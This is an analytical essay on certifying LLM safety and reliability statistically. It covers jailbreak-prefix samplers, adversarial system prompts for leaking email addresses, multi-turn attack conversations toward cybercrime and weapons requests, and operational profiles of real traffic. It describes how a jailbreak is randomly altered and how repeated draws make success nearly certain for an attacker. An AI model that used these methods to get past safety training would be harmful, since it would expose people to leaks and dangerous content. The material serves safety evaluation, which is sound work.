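The abstract of the AISTATS version says that the distributions cover "realistic reading comprehension prompts", with noise that imitates real-world complexity. The prompts have a better claim to realism than any of the prefixes in LLMCert-B, because the entities exist, most of the facts are presumably true, and people do refer to things by different names. Distractors also have a clear counterpart in practice, since many companies use search systems that add retrieved passages to a language model's prompt, and some of those passages are about the wrong person or product.

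Other features have no such counterpart. Hardly anyone writes a question as a chain of arrows or gives a chatbot five numbered answers to choose from. Even in plain English, a question that follows a long path can be odd. Chaudhary and colleagues limit paths to five nodes because longer ones can become meaningless. Their example of a longer one asks for the genre of a popular artist from the country where a certain man died. Without the last hop, the question would fit within the limit but would not be much more natural.

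The medical questions are closer to what a doctor might ask, but some reverse the usual order. One of the nine patterns gives two drugs and asks which disease the first treats and the second must not be used for, whereas a doctor usually starts with the patient's disease and wants to know about drugs. Chaudhary and colleagues call the patterns common but don't report how often such questions come up in practice, and the average weights all nine patterns equally.

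The noise could instead come from observed text. *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro, 2025) tested reading-comprehension models on naturally occurring changes to text and found that performance fell. Training on altered examples, natural or synthetic, reduced the drop but did not eliminate it. For a system that uses search, a tester could also log the passages that the search engine returns for real questions. Those passages would contain distractors in the proportions the model has to handle.

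Passages retrieved by a search engine would also sometimes lack the answer, which LLMCert-C rules out by design. Suppose the search engine finds all the necessary passages for 80% of questions, and the model answers 68% of those correctly and none of the others. Users would then receive a correct answer 0.80 × 0.68, or about 54%, of the time. For the remaining 20% of questions, a good model would report that the text doesn't contain the answer, but the LLMCert-C prompts tell the model to choose one of the given options.

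## Mixtures of jailbreak prompts and attack conversations

People write prompts called jailbreaks to get around a chatbot's safety training, and share them on public websites. LLMCert-B builds the prefixes in its remaining distribution from two of these jailbreaks.

Nobody knows how often people send each jailbreak, so Chaudhary and colleagues had to construct this distribution. As with their other prefixes, the certificates describe average-case behaviour.

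### One jailbreak, altered at random

The main jailbreak came from a public website in January 2024, and the researchers chose it because it ranked highly on public leaderboards. They edited it to encourage gender bias for the BOLD prompts and racial bias for the Decoding Trust prompts. A second jailbreak, the helper, supplies extra instructions. The sampler then builds a prefix in three steps:

1. Keep every sentence of the main jailbreak, in order.
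2. At each gap between sentences, include each of the helper's instructions with probability 0.2, and put the included ones in random order.
3. Replace each token of the result with a random token from the vocabulary, with probability 0.01.

If the helper has M instructions, the probability that a gap receives a particular sequence of t of them is

0.2^t × 0.8^(M−t) / t!

The last step would change about six tokens in a prefix of 600. There are a huge number of possible prefixes, but each is a copy of the same main text with a few tokens changed and some sentences added. The experiments test variations of one attack, although "mixture of jailbreaks" suggests a sample from many.

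On Mistral 7B, changing the two probabilities made no significant difference to the average bounds. This makes the hand-set weights less of a concern, at least for that model. But the researchers used the same main jailbreak throughout, and a different one could change the bounds far more than the rate at which the sampler inserts sentences.

With the edit to the main jailbreak, the prefix asks for biased text, so a failed trial shows that the model followed an instruction it should have resisted. It gives little evidence of how the model treats users who don't ask for biased text.

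### The original text and its altered copies

As a comparison, Chaudhary and colleagues also ran each pair of prompts five times with the unaltered main jailbreak in front. All figures for these older models are rates or intervals for unbiased responses:

| Model | BOLD, unaltered | BOLD, altered | Decoding Trust, unaltered | Decoding Trust, altered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | 41.0% | 0.22–0.42 | 72.9% | 0.85–0.99 |
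| GPT-3.5 | 50.2% | 0.44–0.67 | 56.7% | 0.66–0.88 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 74.1% | 0.60–0.83 | 94.6% | 0.73–0.93 |
| GPT-4 | 99.9% | 0.80–0.96 | 100.0% | 0.93–1.0 |
| Vicuna 7B | 89.4% | 0.90–0.99 | 100.0% | 0.92–1.0 |
| Vicuna 13B | 99.8% | 0.93–1.0 | 76.2% | 0.92–1.0 |

The two Llama 2 models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted both versions almost completely, with average lower limits of 0.91 or more.

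GPT-4's results on BOLD best illustrate why sampling altered versions of a jailbreak is useful. GPT-4 passed 99.9% of the time with the unaltered jailbreak, and a tester who stopped there would have concluded that it was immune. With the altered copies, it passed between 80% and 96% of the time. This fits the researchers' reason for altering the text: developers may have trained a model to resist the well-known version.

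Chaudhary and colleagues conclude more generally that the unaltered jailbreak misses biased behaviour that its altered copies bring out. The table gives mixed support for this. In 12 of the 18 comparisons (nine models on two datasets), the score for the unaltered jailbreak lies inside the average interval for the altered one. In two, GPT-4 on BOLD and Gemini on Decoding Trust, it lies above the interval, which means the altered copies brought out more bias. In the other four it lies below, so random alteration weakened the attack. The clearest of these is Vicuna 13B on Decoding Trust, which scores 76.2% with the unaltered jailbreak, while the interval for the altered one starts at 92%.

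They acknowledge that altering the jailbreak may have made it less effective for some models, and suggest fitting the specification to each model in future work. That would give a harder test, but each model would have its own distribution, so two models' certificates would no longer describe the same prompts.

### Adversarial system prompts

*BEAVER* computes bounds for a single prompt without sampling error and also applies them to a distribution of attacks. The adversarial text goes into the system prompt, which anyone who runs an open model can write. The three tasks are leaking email addresses, completing code insecurely, and continuing a text in a toxic way. For each task, the distribution is uniform over pairs of a base request and an adversarial system prompt, with 100 to 200 system prompts per request. A program assembles the system prompts from a bank of personas and instructions.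 The researchers drew 300 pairs per task and tested five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters.

The certificate concerns the share of these pairs that are "risky". Let P(x) be the probability that the model's response to prompt x passes the automatic test. A prompt is risky if P(x) is below 0.9, so the model has more than a 10% chance of giving a violating response. The verifier gives a lower and an upper bound on P(x), and labels the prompt as follows:

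- risky, if the upper bound is below 0.9;
- safe, if the lower bound is at least 0.9;
- open, if 0.9 falls between the bounds.

Open prompts count as not risky, so the share of prompts labeled "risky" cannot exceed the share that is actually risky. The lower end of the Clopper–Pearson interval for the labeled share is therefore a valid lower bound on both shares.

On the privacy task, the lower limit at 95% confidence was at least 42% for every model. The five intervals overlap, so the results don't show that any model leaks on fewer prompts than another. On the code task, the lower limit was at least 27% for every model and 46% for Llama 3.3 70B. On the toxicity task, it ranged from 14% for Qwen3 4B to 90%. The paper's introduction applies the 42% figure to all three tasks, which these results contradict.

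The 42% is a lower bound on the share of prompts with more than a 10% chance of a leak, not a leak rate. It guarantees only that more than 4.2% of responses contain a leak. Suppose one model leaks 11% of the time on every prompt, and another always leaks on 42% of prompts and never on the rest. The first has the worse certificate because all of its prompts exceed the 10% threshold, but the second leaks nearly four times as often.

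On toxicity, Qwen3 4B had 54 risky prompts, 142 safe ones and 104 that stayed open, so the true share of risky prompts in the sample could be anywhere from 18% to 53%.

A model could also fail the privacy test without having memorised anything. Each base request lists five people with their email addresses, all from the same domain, and then names a sixth person. A response violates the test if it contains any of 3,294 addresses from the leaked Enron emails. Companies tend to form addresses from names in a regular way, so a model could produce a listed address by following the pattern in the five examples. Certifying the same requests without the adversarial system prompts would help show how much the attacks contribute. When Chaudhary and colleagues made a similar comparison in their Lumos privacy test, the jailbreaks left Qwen3's average upper limit unchanged. If the same holds here, much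 of the 42% comes from the requests, and the attacks add little.

The distribution also seems small enough to test completely. With 50 base requests and 100 to 200 system prompts for each, the privacy task has at most 10,000 pairs, assuming that the system prompts form fixed lists. The researchers report verifying 300 prompts in under 25 minutes on one processor for most of the models. At that speed, testing all 10,000 would take about 14 hours. The certificate would then need no confidence level, because it would be an exact count over a list of prompts assembled by a program.

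### Attack conversations as random walks

People often use several messages to try to get something a model refuses to give. *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) certifies models against such conversations. Chaudhary and colleagues later rewrote the paper's specifications in Lumos.

Wang and colleagues took 68 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark, of which 28 concern chemical or biological weapons and 40 concern cybercrime. For each one, language models wrote queries on related but less harmful matters, and the researchers kept 100. In the resulting graph, an edge joins two queries whose meanings have a similarity score between 0.4 and 0.8, which leaves out near-duplicates. A sampler then draws five queries and sends them in one conversation. There are four samplers:

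- The first picks queries from the whole set and puts a jailbreak in front of each with probability 0.2.
- The second walks along the edges, so each query resembles the one before.
- The third does the same, but its last query must resemble the harmful request.
- The fourth is the adaptive variant, which favours queries nearer the harmful request, or further from it after a refusal, by 2.5 to 1.

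All other choices are uniform over the queries allowed at that point, so the probability of a walk is the product of 1 divided by the number of options at each step. As with walks through a knowledge graph, conversations that pass through queries with few links are more likely than others. In the first sampler, about 33% of conversations (0.8⁵) contain no jailbreak.

GPT-4o judged whether the model had given a catastrophic response. Each certificate uses 50 conversations and bounds the probability of failure, so here low numbers are good. These are the median limits over the 40 cybercrime requests, rounded to two decimal places:

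| Model | Random queries, some with jailbreaks | Walk | Walk ending near the request | Adaptive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nova Premier | 0.00–0.07 | 0.00–0.11 | 0.00–0.11 | 0.00–0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.03–0.21 | 0.12–0.37 | 0.20–0.47 | 0.20–0.47 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.09–0.31 | 0.23–0.51 | 0.31–0.60 | 0.32–0.61 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.37–0.66 | 0.26–0.55 | 0.43–0.72 | 0.39–0.68 |
| Mistral Large | 0.65–0.89 | 0.40–0.69 | 0.53–0.81 | 0.57–0.83 |
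| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.72–0.94 | 0.47–0.75 | 0.54–0.81 | 0.54–0.81 |

DeepSeek-R1 with jailbreaks produced the paper's headline figure, a lower limit of over 70%. Most of the rates were lower on chemical and biological requests. Claude's median interval for these requests was 0.001 to 0.106 under all four samplers. DeepSeek's and Mistral's was 0.554 to 0.821 under the first sampler. Nova's low rates come largely from guardrails that block content, so its certificate covers those guardrails as well as the model.

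The sampler that produced the most failures varied by model. Jailbreaks produced the most in DeepSeek and Mistral but the fewest in Claude and gpt-oss, where even the plain walk produced more. Testing with only the first sampler would put Claude's failure rate at around one conversation in ten, but with the third it is closer to one in three.

Wang and colleagues also compared the certificates with fixed tests built from the same queries, counting how often a certificate's lower limit exceeded the fixed test's failure rate by more than 5 percentage points. For DeepSeek on cybercrime, this happened in 157 of 160 cases when the fixed test sent each query alone. They infer that single-message tests greatly underestimate the risk. That is probably right, but a five-message conversation also gives the model five chances to fail. If each message had a 10% chance of producing a catastrophic response,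 regardless of the earlier messages, a conversation would have a 41% chance of producing at least one.

The fixed test with five-message sequences is a fairer comparison. Across all six models and both subjects, the certificate's lower limit exceeded the fixed test's result by the same margin in 173 of 1,632 cases, or about one in ten. Random conversations therefore sometimes uncover much more than fixed ones, but the difference is usually too small to detect with 50 draws. The paper doesn't count the cases where the fixed sequences did worse than the certificate's upper limit.

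Wang and colleagues varied the sampler settings on one randomly chosen request. The number of queries, the similarity thresholds and the adaptive weights had only modest effects. Conversation length mattered more, with longer conversations raising the bounds for Llama, DeepSeek and Claude. The bounds therefore depend on the choice of five messages, as they would on the weights of a sampling program.

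### Attackers choose their prompts

All of these distributions face an objection that doesn't depend on their details. It has four premises:

1. Attackers choose prompts for their effect and do not draw them at random.
2. Attackers change their prompts when a model refuses, and again when developers block something that used to work.
3. So no distribution fixed in advance gives the frequencies of the prompts that attackers will send.
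4. A certificate bounds the failure rate under one distribution fixed in advance.

It follows that a certificate does not bound attackers' success, even if its sampler can produce every attack anyone has seen so far.

This objection goes further than Chaudhary and colleagues' admission that the distribution of jailbreaks is unknown. An unknown distribution could be estimated by collecting data, but according to the objection, the data would go out of date, partly because developers would use them to fix the model.

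The first premise is easier to dispute. Many people who try a jailbreak copy one from a website without studying it. If a few popular texts accounted for most attempts in a given month, a sampler that drew them in proportion to their use would match what these people sent that month fairly well. LLMCert-B doesn't sample this way, because it uses one main jailbreak text and has no usage data, but it could. The second premise would then limit how long the certificate stayed relevant. Both premises seem true for skilled attackers.

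One response is to build the adaptation into the sampler. Wang and colleagues do this in part with their fourth distribution. They add that a second language model could rewrite the queries in light of the conversation, provided that the tester treats that model as part of the attack. A certificate would then bound the success of that attacker. This helps because premise 3 no longer rules out everything that reacts to the model. But the rule for reacting is still fixed in advance, and a person can use a better one. The paper's rule is simple, and for Claude and DeepSeek on cybercrime it gave the same median intervals as the walk that ends near the request and ignores the model's answers.

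Another response is to give up averages. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) bounds the probability that a conversation stays safe along the worst feasible path. It sorts conversations into modes, which are regions of the numerical space that represents their meaning. It bounds the chance of a safe turn separately for each mode and for each move between modes, then takes the lowest total over all the routes a conversation could follow. The aim is a better bound than pᵏ, where p is the lowest probability of a safe response in any situation and k is the number of turns. That simpler bound soon becomes useless, since with p = 0.95 it is 77% after five turns and 36% after twenty.

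A bound of this kind would answer the objection because it holds whichever route the attacker picks. But it doesn't cover an attacker who does something that the modes and transitions leave out, much as LLMCert-B's sampler doesn't cover a new jailbreak.

### Repeated draws

The best reply to the objection concedes that attackers are not samplers and points out that anyone can use one. Suppose a random draw makes the model fail with probability r. The chance that k independent draws all leave the model behaving well is (1 − r)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one failure is

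1 − (1 − r)ᵏ

With r = 5% and k = 50, this is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. An attacker who has the sampling program needs no skill and no knowledge of the model. Chaudhary and colleagues report that a certificate, which consists of 50 draws, takes one or two minutes for a reasonably fast model.

At higher failure rates, very few draws are needed to produce a failure. If GPT-4 fails on a BOLD prompt at a rate of 12%, the middle of its average interval, 24 draws would produce at least one failure with 95% probability. For Mistral 7B, the middle is 68%, and three draws would be enough. Using the lower limit instead of the middle gives a more careful estimate. In half of the cybercrime cases, Claude Sonnet 4 had a lower limit of at least 19.5% under the walk that ends near the request. If the true rate in any of those cases is at least that high, 14 separate conversations would produce at least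 one catastrophic response with at least 95% probability.

The formula requires the failure rate for the attacker's own goal, and an average over many goals can mislead. In the Lumos privacy test, Qwen3 practically always leaked on three of the ten base prompts, and there was no proof that it leaked on the other seven. Treating this as r = 30% would suggest that 50 draws make a leak almost certain. But if the other seven never leak, an attacker who wants one of those addresses will not get it, however many draws they make. Local certificates help here because each one concerns a single request.

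The calculation also assumes that nobody stops the attacker. A company that runs its model behind an account system can watch for repeated attempts. Suppose that it closes the account with probability d after each failed attempt. The attacker's chance of ever succeeding is then

r / (1 − (1 − r)(1 − d))

With r = 5%, this is 51% if d is 5% and 21% if d is 20%. For an open model that people run on their own machines, d is zero, so the attacker can keep trying for as long as they like.

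### Bad results and good results

The reply works for bad results only. Let r_D be the failure rate under the sampler D, and let r* be the highest success rate that any attack strategy could achieve. Drawing from D is itself a strategy, so

r* ≥ r_D

A lower limit on r_D is therefore also a lower limit on r*. If a model often fails on prompts from a sampler that takes little compute, it is at least that easy to attack. An upper limit on r_D gives no upper limit on r*, so a good certificate shows that the model rarely fails on prompts from D but doesn't rule out other attacks.

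Several models in these experiments looked safe on one test but not on another that also took little effort, and none of the tests involved a determined attacker. GPT-4 looked safe on BOLD with the unaltered jailbreak, Vicuna 13B on Decoding Trust with the altered copies, and Claude Sonnet 4 with random queries.

A good certificate also gives little protection against an attacker who uses the same sampler. After 50 draws without a failure, the lower limit L for the model's success rate satisfies L⁵⁰ = 0.025. If the true rate were equal to L, an attacker who made another 50 draws would therefore have a 97.5% chance of getting at least one failure. To keep that probability below 5%, a tester needs about 3,600 draws without a failure. Wang and colleagues suggest that Claude "may be acceptable" for a third group of HarmBench requests, on illegal activities, where the highest median upper limit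 on its failure rate was 0.137. At a failure rate of 13.7%, 20 conversations would produce at least one catastrophic response about 95% of the time.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* gives a lower bound on the probability that a model responds harmfully to a prompt. *BEAVER* criticizes this method because a lower bound can show that the model is unsafe on that prompt but never that it is safe. BEAVER bounds the probability from both sides, so it can also show that the model is safe on a prompt. Results on single prompts still can't show that the model is safe against an attacker, because a model that is safe on one prompt may be unsafe on another that the attacker could write.

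Likewise, a bad result matters only if the failures are something an attacker wants or would hurt someone else. In the conversation tests, some of the responses that the judge model flags as catastrophic may be of no use to anyone. In the bias tests, the person who pastes in the jailbreak has asked for the biased text and is usually the only one to read it. Mistral 7B's interval of 0.22 to 0.42 shows that a public jailbreak defeated its safety training more often than not, which would worry a company whose users might publish the biased text.

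## Populations of prompts whose failure rate could matter

People usually read a certificate because they want to know how often a model will fail somewhere in particular, such as in a company's help desk. The prompts they care about are the target population. It may consist of prompts that people really send, or of prompts that a standard prescribes. Four kinds seem most likely to matter:

| Target population | Who needs its failure rate | What one draw is | Can anyone sample it? |
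| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The traffic that a deployed system receives | The company that runs the system, and anyone who oversees it | A prompt, a conversation or a user | The company can sample past traffic, but outsiders need published logs |
| The intended use of one application | The business that builds it, and its customers | A complete task, such as settling a billing dispute | Only by guesswork before launch, and from records afterwards |
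| Attempts at misuse | Safety teams and governments | One attempt, or one person who makes many | Only the attempts that somebody detects |
| A population that a standard prescribes | Regulators, and buyers who compare products | Whatever the standard says | Yes, if the standard is precise enough |

The same model can have a different failure rate on each population of prompts. A general chatbot gets requests for recipes, homework help and love letters, while a billing assistant gets almost only billing complaints. If such complaints make up less than 1% of the chatbot's traffic, it could fail on every one of them and still have an overall failure rate of 1%.

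Misuse is the hardest population to sample, because successful attempts are more likely to escape notice. Suppose people make 1,000 attempts and 100 succeed. A monitor that catches 90% of the unsuccessful attempts but only 30% of the successful ones records 810 unsuccessful attempts and 30 successful ones, which gives a success rate of 3.6% instead of the true 10%. The records also go out of date as attackers adapt to the model.

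A population of prompts prescribed by a standard is the easiest to sample. A company whose model has to pass the standard's test needs to know the model's failure rate on those prompts, even if no user ever sends one. Whether that rate should matter to anyone else depends on why the prompts were chosen.

### Counting prompts, conversations or users

Even with the population settled, the failure rate depends on what counts as one draw. Suppose that in one week 90 of a service's 100 users send 10 prompts each, and the other 10 send 210 each. The model fails on 5% of the light users' prompts and 1% of the heavy users' prompts, and the failures are independent. Then

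- 2.2% of prompts fail, since heavy users send 70% of them;
- the average of the users' own failure rates is 4.6%;
- about 45% of users meet at least one failure.

All of these figures correctly describe the same week. A company that pays for each mistake needs the first, and one that worries about losing customers may need the last.

When each draw is a conversation, the tester also has to decide where it ends. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) uses the example of a customer-support model that handles billing disputes. A conversation ends when the customer gets an adequate answer, is transferred to a human, gives up, or reaches a length limit. The tester must decide which of these endings are failures. If giving up isn't counted as a failure, a model can improve its score by frustrating customers until they leave.

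Real traffic also breaks the independence that certificates rely on. Prompts from one user tend to resemble each other, so they carry less information than the same number from different users. If each user contributes m prompts and ρ is the correlation between outcomes for the same user, n prompts are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 2,000 prompts from 100 users and a correlation of 0.2, that is about 417. A tester who ignored this would report an interval less than half as wide as it should be. Drawing one prompt per user avoids the problem, at the price of a different weighting, because heavy users then count no more than light ones.

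### The operational profile

Software engineers faced the same difficulty decades before chatbots. A fault in a program causes a failure only when an input triggers it, so two people who run identical copies on different inputs can have very different failure rates.

Musa and Ackerman (1989) point out in *Quantifying Software Validation* that all but the most trivial programs have far too many combinations of inputs to test. They recommend statistical testing that concentrates on how people use the software instead of on its internal structure. Such testing needs an operational profile, which lists everything users do with the program and gives each item a probability.

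In a 1993 article, John Musa of AT&T Bell Laboratories described how to build an operational profile. An engineer first lists the types of customer, then the types of user within each, the modes in which the system runs, the functions users need in each mode, and the operations that carry out those functions. At every level, the engineer estimates how often each item occurs, using records of earlier versions where they exist. In an example of a telephone service from Musa (1999), the probability is 0.18 for a voice call that is answered without a pager, 0.17 for the same type of call with no answer, and 0.15 for a fax call.

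If a program always responds to an input in the same way, its failure rate in use is

Σ P(x) × fail(x), summed over every input x

where P(x) is the probability of x in the operational profile, and fail(x) is 1 if the program fails on x and 0 otherwise. Certification papers compute the same kind of sum, with weights from a sampling program in place of P.

Zhao illustrates why these weights matter with a study by Adams of nine large IBM software products. About a third of the observed faults would each cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2. So the number of faults that testers find is a poor measure of a program's reliability.

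Rare events still belong in the profile. A background paper in the National Academies' *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1999) states as a fundamental principle that a population's description should include "the infrequent and exceptional as well as the common and typical". For software, it defines the population as all possible scenarios of use, each with its correct frequency.

Getting the frequencies right is hard even with real users. *Application of Software Reliability Modeling to Product Quality and Test Process* (1990) describes a large industrial system whose reliability in a beta test, a trial release to real users, differed from what its engineers had expected. The paper attributes this to a difference in operational profile, meaning that the beta users used the system differently from the group whose use the prediction was based on.

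### Operational profiles for neural networks

Researchers borrowed the idea for image classifiers before they did so for language models. In *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation and Operational Profiles*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) divide the space of possible inputs into small cells. They estimate how often the classifier is wrong within each cell and how often inputs from that cell occur in use. Combining the two estimates gives a probability of misclassification per input, with a confidence level. In effect, this weights the local certificates of neural network verification by how often the inputs they cover occur in use.

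In a companion paper, *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) apply the same reasoning to the search for failures. They argue that most testing methods ignore the operational profile and may waste effort on adversarial examples that hardly ever occur. They propose searching for examples that users are relatively likely to encounter.

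*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) defines reliability as the probability that a language model completes a stated number of future tasks without a failure, when the tasks come from a given operational profile. A model that succeeds on 87% of tasks has a reliability of only 25% over ten tasks.

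They tested GPT-4o on two sets of reading questions. It answered about 91% correctly on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions, and about 55% on RACE-H, which comes from school English exams. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 90% and 84%. The overall rates under two different mixes follow by simple averaging:

| Model | 10% RACE-H, 90% BoolQ | 90% RACE-H, 10% BoolQ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 59% |
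| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89% | 85% |

Someone who doesn't know the mix can still be fairly confident about Sonnet's success rate, but not about GPT-4o's. Zhao suggests using a range of plausible profiles in such cases, which here would mean reporting that GPT-4o succeeds between 59% and 87% of the time. The range is wide because the tester has no usage data to narrow it.

Neither mix comes from observed use, although the method has a place for a measured operational profile. In their main results, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues set the weights in proportion to the sizes of the test sets, which they say was for simplicity. This gave reasoning 85% and coding 15%. Their model also assumes that each task starts in a fresh session, which excludes long conversations and work where the language model retains information from earlier steps.

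Language models add a further layer, because people word the same request in many ways. Zhao calls the underlying request a demand. If P(d) is how often demand d occurs, K(x | d) is how often people express it as prompt x, and r(x) is the model's failure rate on that prompt, the failure rate in use is

Σ P(d) × [Σ K(x | d) × r(x)]

with the outer sum over demands and the inner sum over wordings. The wording can matter enormously. Zhao cites an experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which the accuracy of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model differed by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. That shows how far r(x) can vary, though the effect on users depends on which formats they use.

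In LLMCert-B, the pivot in this formula is the demand, and random prefixes take the place of K. This local certificate therefore estimates only the inner sum for one demand, with prefixes that hardly any user would write. A tester could keep the structure and collect K from users, for instance by recording how they rephrase a request when the first answer disappoints them. Zhao recommends using historical edits of this kind, and warns that closeness in a model's numerical representation doesn't establish that two prompts make the same request.

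### What is known about real prompts

Two large public collections contain prompts that people sent to language models. LMSYS-Chat-1M, released in 2023, has one million conversations with 25 models, from about 210,000 IP addresses. The conversations came from a public demonstration of the Vicuna model and from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare models. WildChat, released in 2024, has about a million conversations with ChatGPT. Its users received free access in return for agreeing that their conversations could be recorded and published.

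Anyone can sample prompts from these collections at random, but the users who wrote them were not randomly selected. The LMSYS-Chat-1M paper warns that most of its users were hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try out models. WildChat attracted people willing to give up privacy for free access, and its paper suggests that anonymity may have drawn users who wanted toxic content. A certificate over either collection would apply to real prompts, which is an advantage over most constructed distributions, but those prompts came from an unusual group of people in 2023 or 2024.

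Companies that run chatbots can sample their own traffic. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues studied about 1.1 million conversations from ChatGPT's consumer plans. Language models sorted the messages by topic, so no researcher had to read them. The sample excludes business accounts, minors, deleted conversations and people who had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues call the study's data the most comprehensive on how groups of users interact with ChatGPT, and compare the data to an operational profile.

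Anthropic's Economic Index report of September 2025 used a million conversations from its Claude app and a million requests that customers' software sent to Claude. Computing and mathematics accounted for about 36% of the conversations and 44% of the software requests. In the ChatGPT study, programming made up about 4% of messages. The two companies define their categories differently, but that probably explains only part of the gap. A tester who weighted Claude's failure rates by ChatGPT's mix of topics would be estimating the failure rate for a population that Claude doesn't serve.

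These studies publish the share of each topic but keep the prompts private, so an outsider can use the shares as weights but has to find prompts for each topic elsewhere. The topics are also broad. "Health advice" includes both how to treat a blister and how to combine two heart drugs, and a model may fail at very different rates on the two.

Privacy measures also make such studies less complete. Clio, a tool Anthropic built for these studies, has a language model summarise conversations, groups similar summaries and discards groups that are too small. This protects people who might be recognisable from an unusual conversation, but it also removes rare topics from the results, and some of the most serious failures may occur on those topics.

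A company with logs of an old model's conversations can test a new model by replaying them. It deletes the old model's last reply from a conversation, has the new model write another, and checks the result. The prompts and their frequencies are real, at least for the recorded period. But the user was responding to the old model's earlier replies, and the log doesn't contain what the user would have written if the new model had taken the conversation in another direction. Replay therefore suits failures that appear in a single reply better than ones that build up over several.

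Logs also go out of date. Zhao cites work by Chen and colleagues that found large differences between versions of ChatGPT only months apart. Users change too. Suppose a model fails on half of all tax questions, and these make up 10% of its traffic. They add 5 percentage points to the overall failure rate. If disappointed users stop asking and the share drops to 1%, tax questions add only half a point, although the model is no better at tax. A later model that handled tax well might bring those users back with harder questions. The company would have to keep sampling to notice either change.

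### Rare and serious failures

The failure rates described so far count every failure equally, so a clumsy sentence counts as much as the disclosure of somebody's bank details. One remedy is to score each kind of failure by severity and estimate the average score per prompt, but someone must then decide how many clumsy sentences are as bad as one disclosure. Another is to bound the rate of serious failures separately.

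Zhao's customer-support example takes the second approach. The business accepts the service only if the upper 95% confidence bound on failures of "severity 3 or higher" is below 2.5% of billing conversations. Such failures might include giving materially wrong advice or disclosing private account details. The numbers are hypothetical, but they show that such a claim can need few samples. If the conversations are independent draws from the right population, 119 conversations with no serious failures would be enough, or 188 with one. Most of the work is in establishing that the conversations represent the customers and in judging severity correctly.

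For more serious failures, 2.5% is far too high. ChatGPT's users were sending about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, so a failure that happened once in a million messages would have occurred about 2,500 times a day. A tester would need about 3.7 million draws without a failure to get the upper end of a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval down to one in a million.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such failures from much smaller samples. A prompt that produced a safe answer once may still have a small chance of producing a harmful one. They call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. A few prompts usually have much higher values than the rest, and the method predicts how high the highest will be in a larger sample:

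1. Draw between 100 and 1,000 prompts, and estimate the elicitation probability p of each. This can be done by sampling many answers or by reading off the probabilities that the model assigns to a given harmful text.
2. Convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), which spreads out the very small values.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to them. The line relates the score to the logarithm of the fraction of prompts that score at least as high.
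4. Extend the line to the fraction of interest, such as one prompt in 100,000, and convert the score back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. It implies that −log p shrinks by a constant factor each time the sample grows tenfold. Take an invented case in which the factor is one half:

| The highest-risk prompt in | −log p | p |
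| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 prompts | 16 | 0.00001% |
| 1,000 prompts | 8 | 0.03% |
| 10,000 prompts | 4 | 1.8% |
| 100,000 prompts | 2 | 13.5% |

A test with 1,000 prompts and one answer each would almost certainly find no failures here, even though a deployment with 100,000 prompts would include a prompt that fails more than 13% of the time.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on 2024 Claude models, using requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, another language model wrote 100,000 prompts. The researchers made forecasts from a small part of these and compared them with results from samples of 10,000 to 90,000. The predicted highest probability was within a factor of ten of the true one 72% of the time, and 86% of the time for forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000. The average error was a factor of about 50, with the large errors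 mostly among tiny probabilities. The method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

They also forecast the chance that at least one answer in a whole deployment would be harmful. This chance can be high even if every prompt is nearly safe. For example, it is over 99% for 500,000 prompts that each have a one in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer.

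The most important assumption for certification is that the test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. In these experiments a language model wrote both, so the assumption was true by construction. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model and users may find new uses for it. They hope that past prompts will often represent future ones, and suggest updating the forecasts during deployment. The method therefore helps with the difference in scale between a test and a deployment, but does not help a tester who has sampled the wrong population. For example, a tester who sampled random-token prefixes would get a prediction for the worst of a very large number of random-token prefixes.

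The fitted line can also miss some kinds of failure entirely. If one prompt in a million contains a password that unlocks harmful behaviour, and no similar prompt has any effect, the ten highest scores in a sample of 1,000 will contain no sign of it. Jones and colleagues give a related warning that a small test set may not capture the extreme end of the distribution.

### Does a stress test need a population?

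Someone who designs a stress test can reasonably decline to name a target population. Car-safety laboratories run cars into a barrier at a fixed speed rather than driving them on a random sample of roads, and the rarity of such crashes is no objection to the test. On this view, the certification papers supply the test, and the user decides which model to put through it.

Zhao's distinction between two purposes of testing supports part of this defence. Developers use debug testing to find failures they can fix, and they deliberately favour hard cases. Acceptance testing assesses whether a system is reliable enough for its intended use. Zhao compares them to driving lessons and a driving exam. An instructor may spend an hour on reversing round corners to find and correct a weakness, even though that hour would not be representative of ordinary driving.

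A developer can also run a stress test before launch, when there are no users to sample. If the failure is serious enough, knowing how often it will occur may not change what the developer should do. Random draws are still useful without a population, because an interval helps to show whether the difference between two models is more than luck.

Chaudhary and colleagues partly share this view, since they invite developers to supply their own distributions. For fields where racial bias is a threat, they propose prefixes that openly encourage it, "to stress-test the trustworthiness of the models". Their tool is meant for general use, so it would be unfair to criticise it because its examples don't describe every developer's users.

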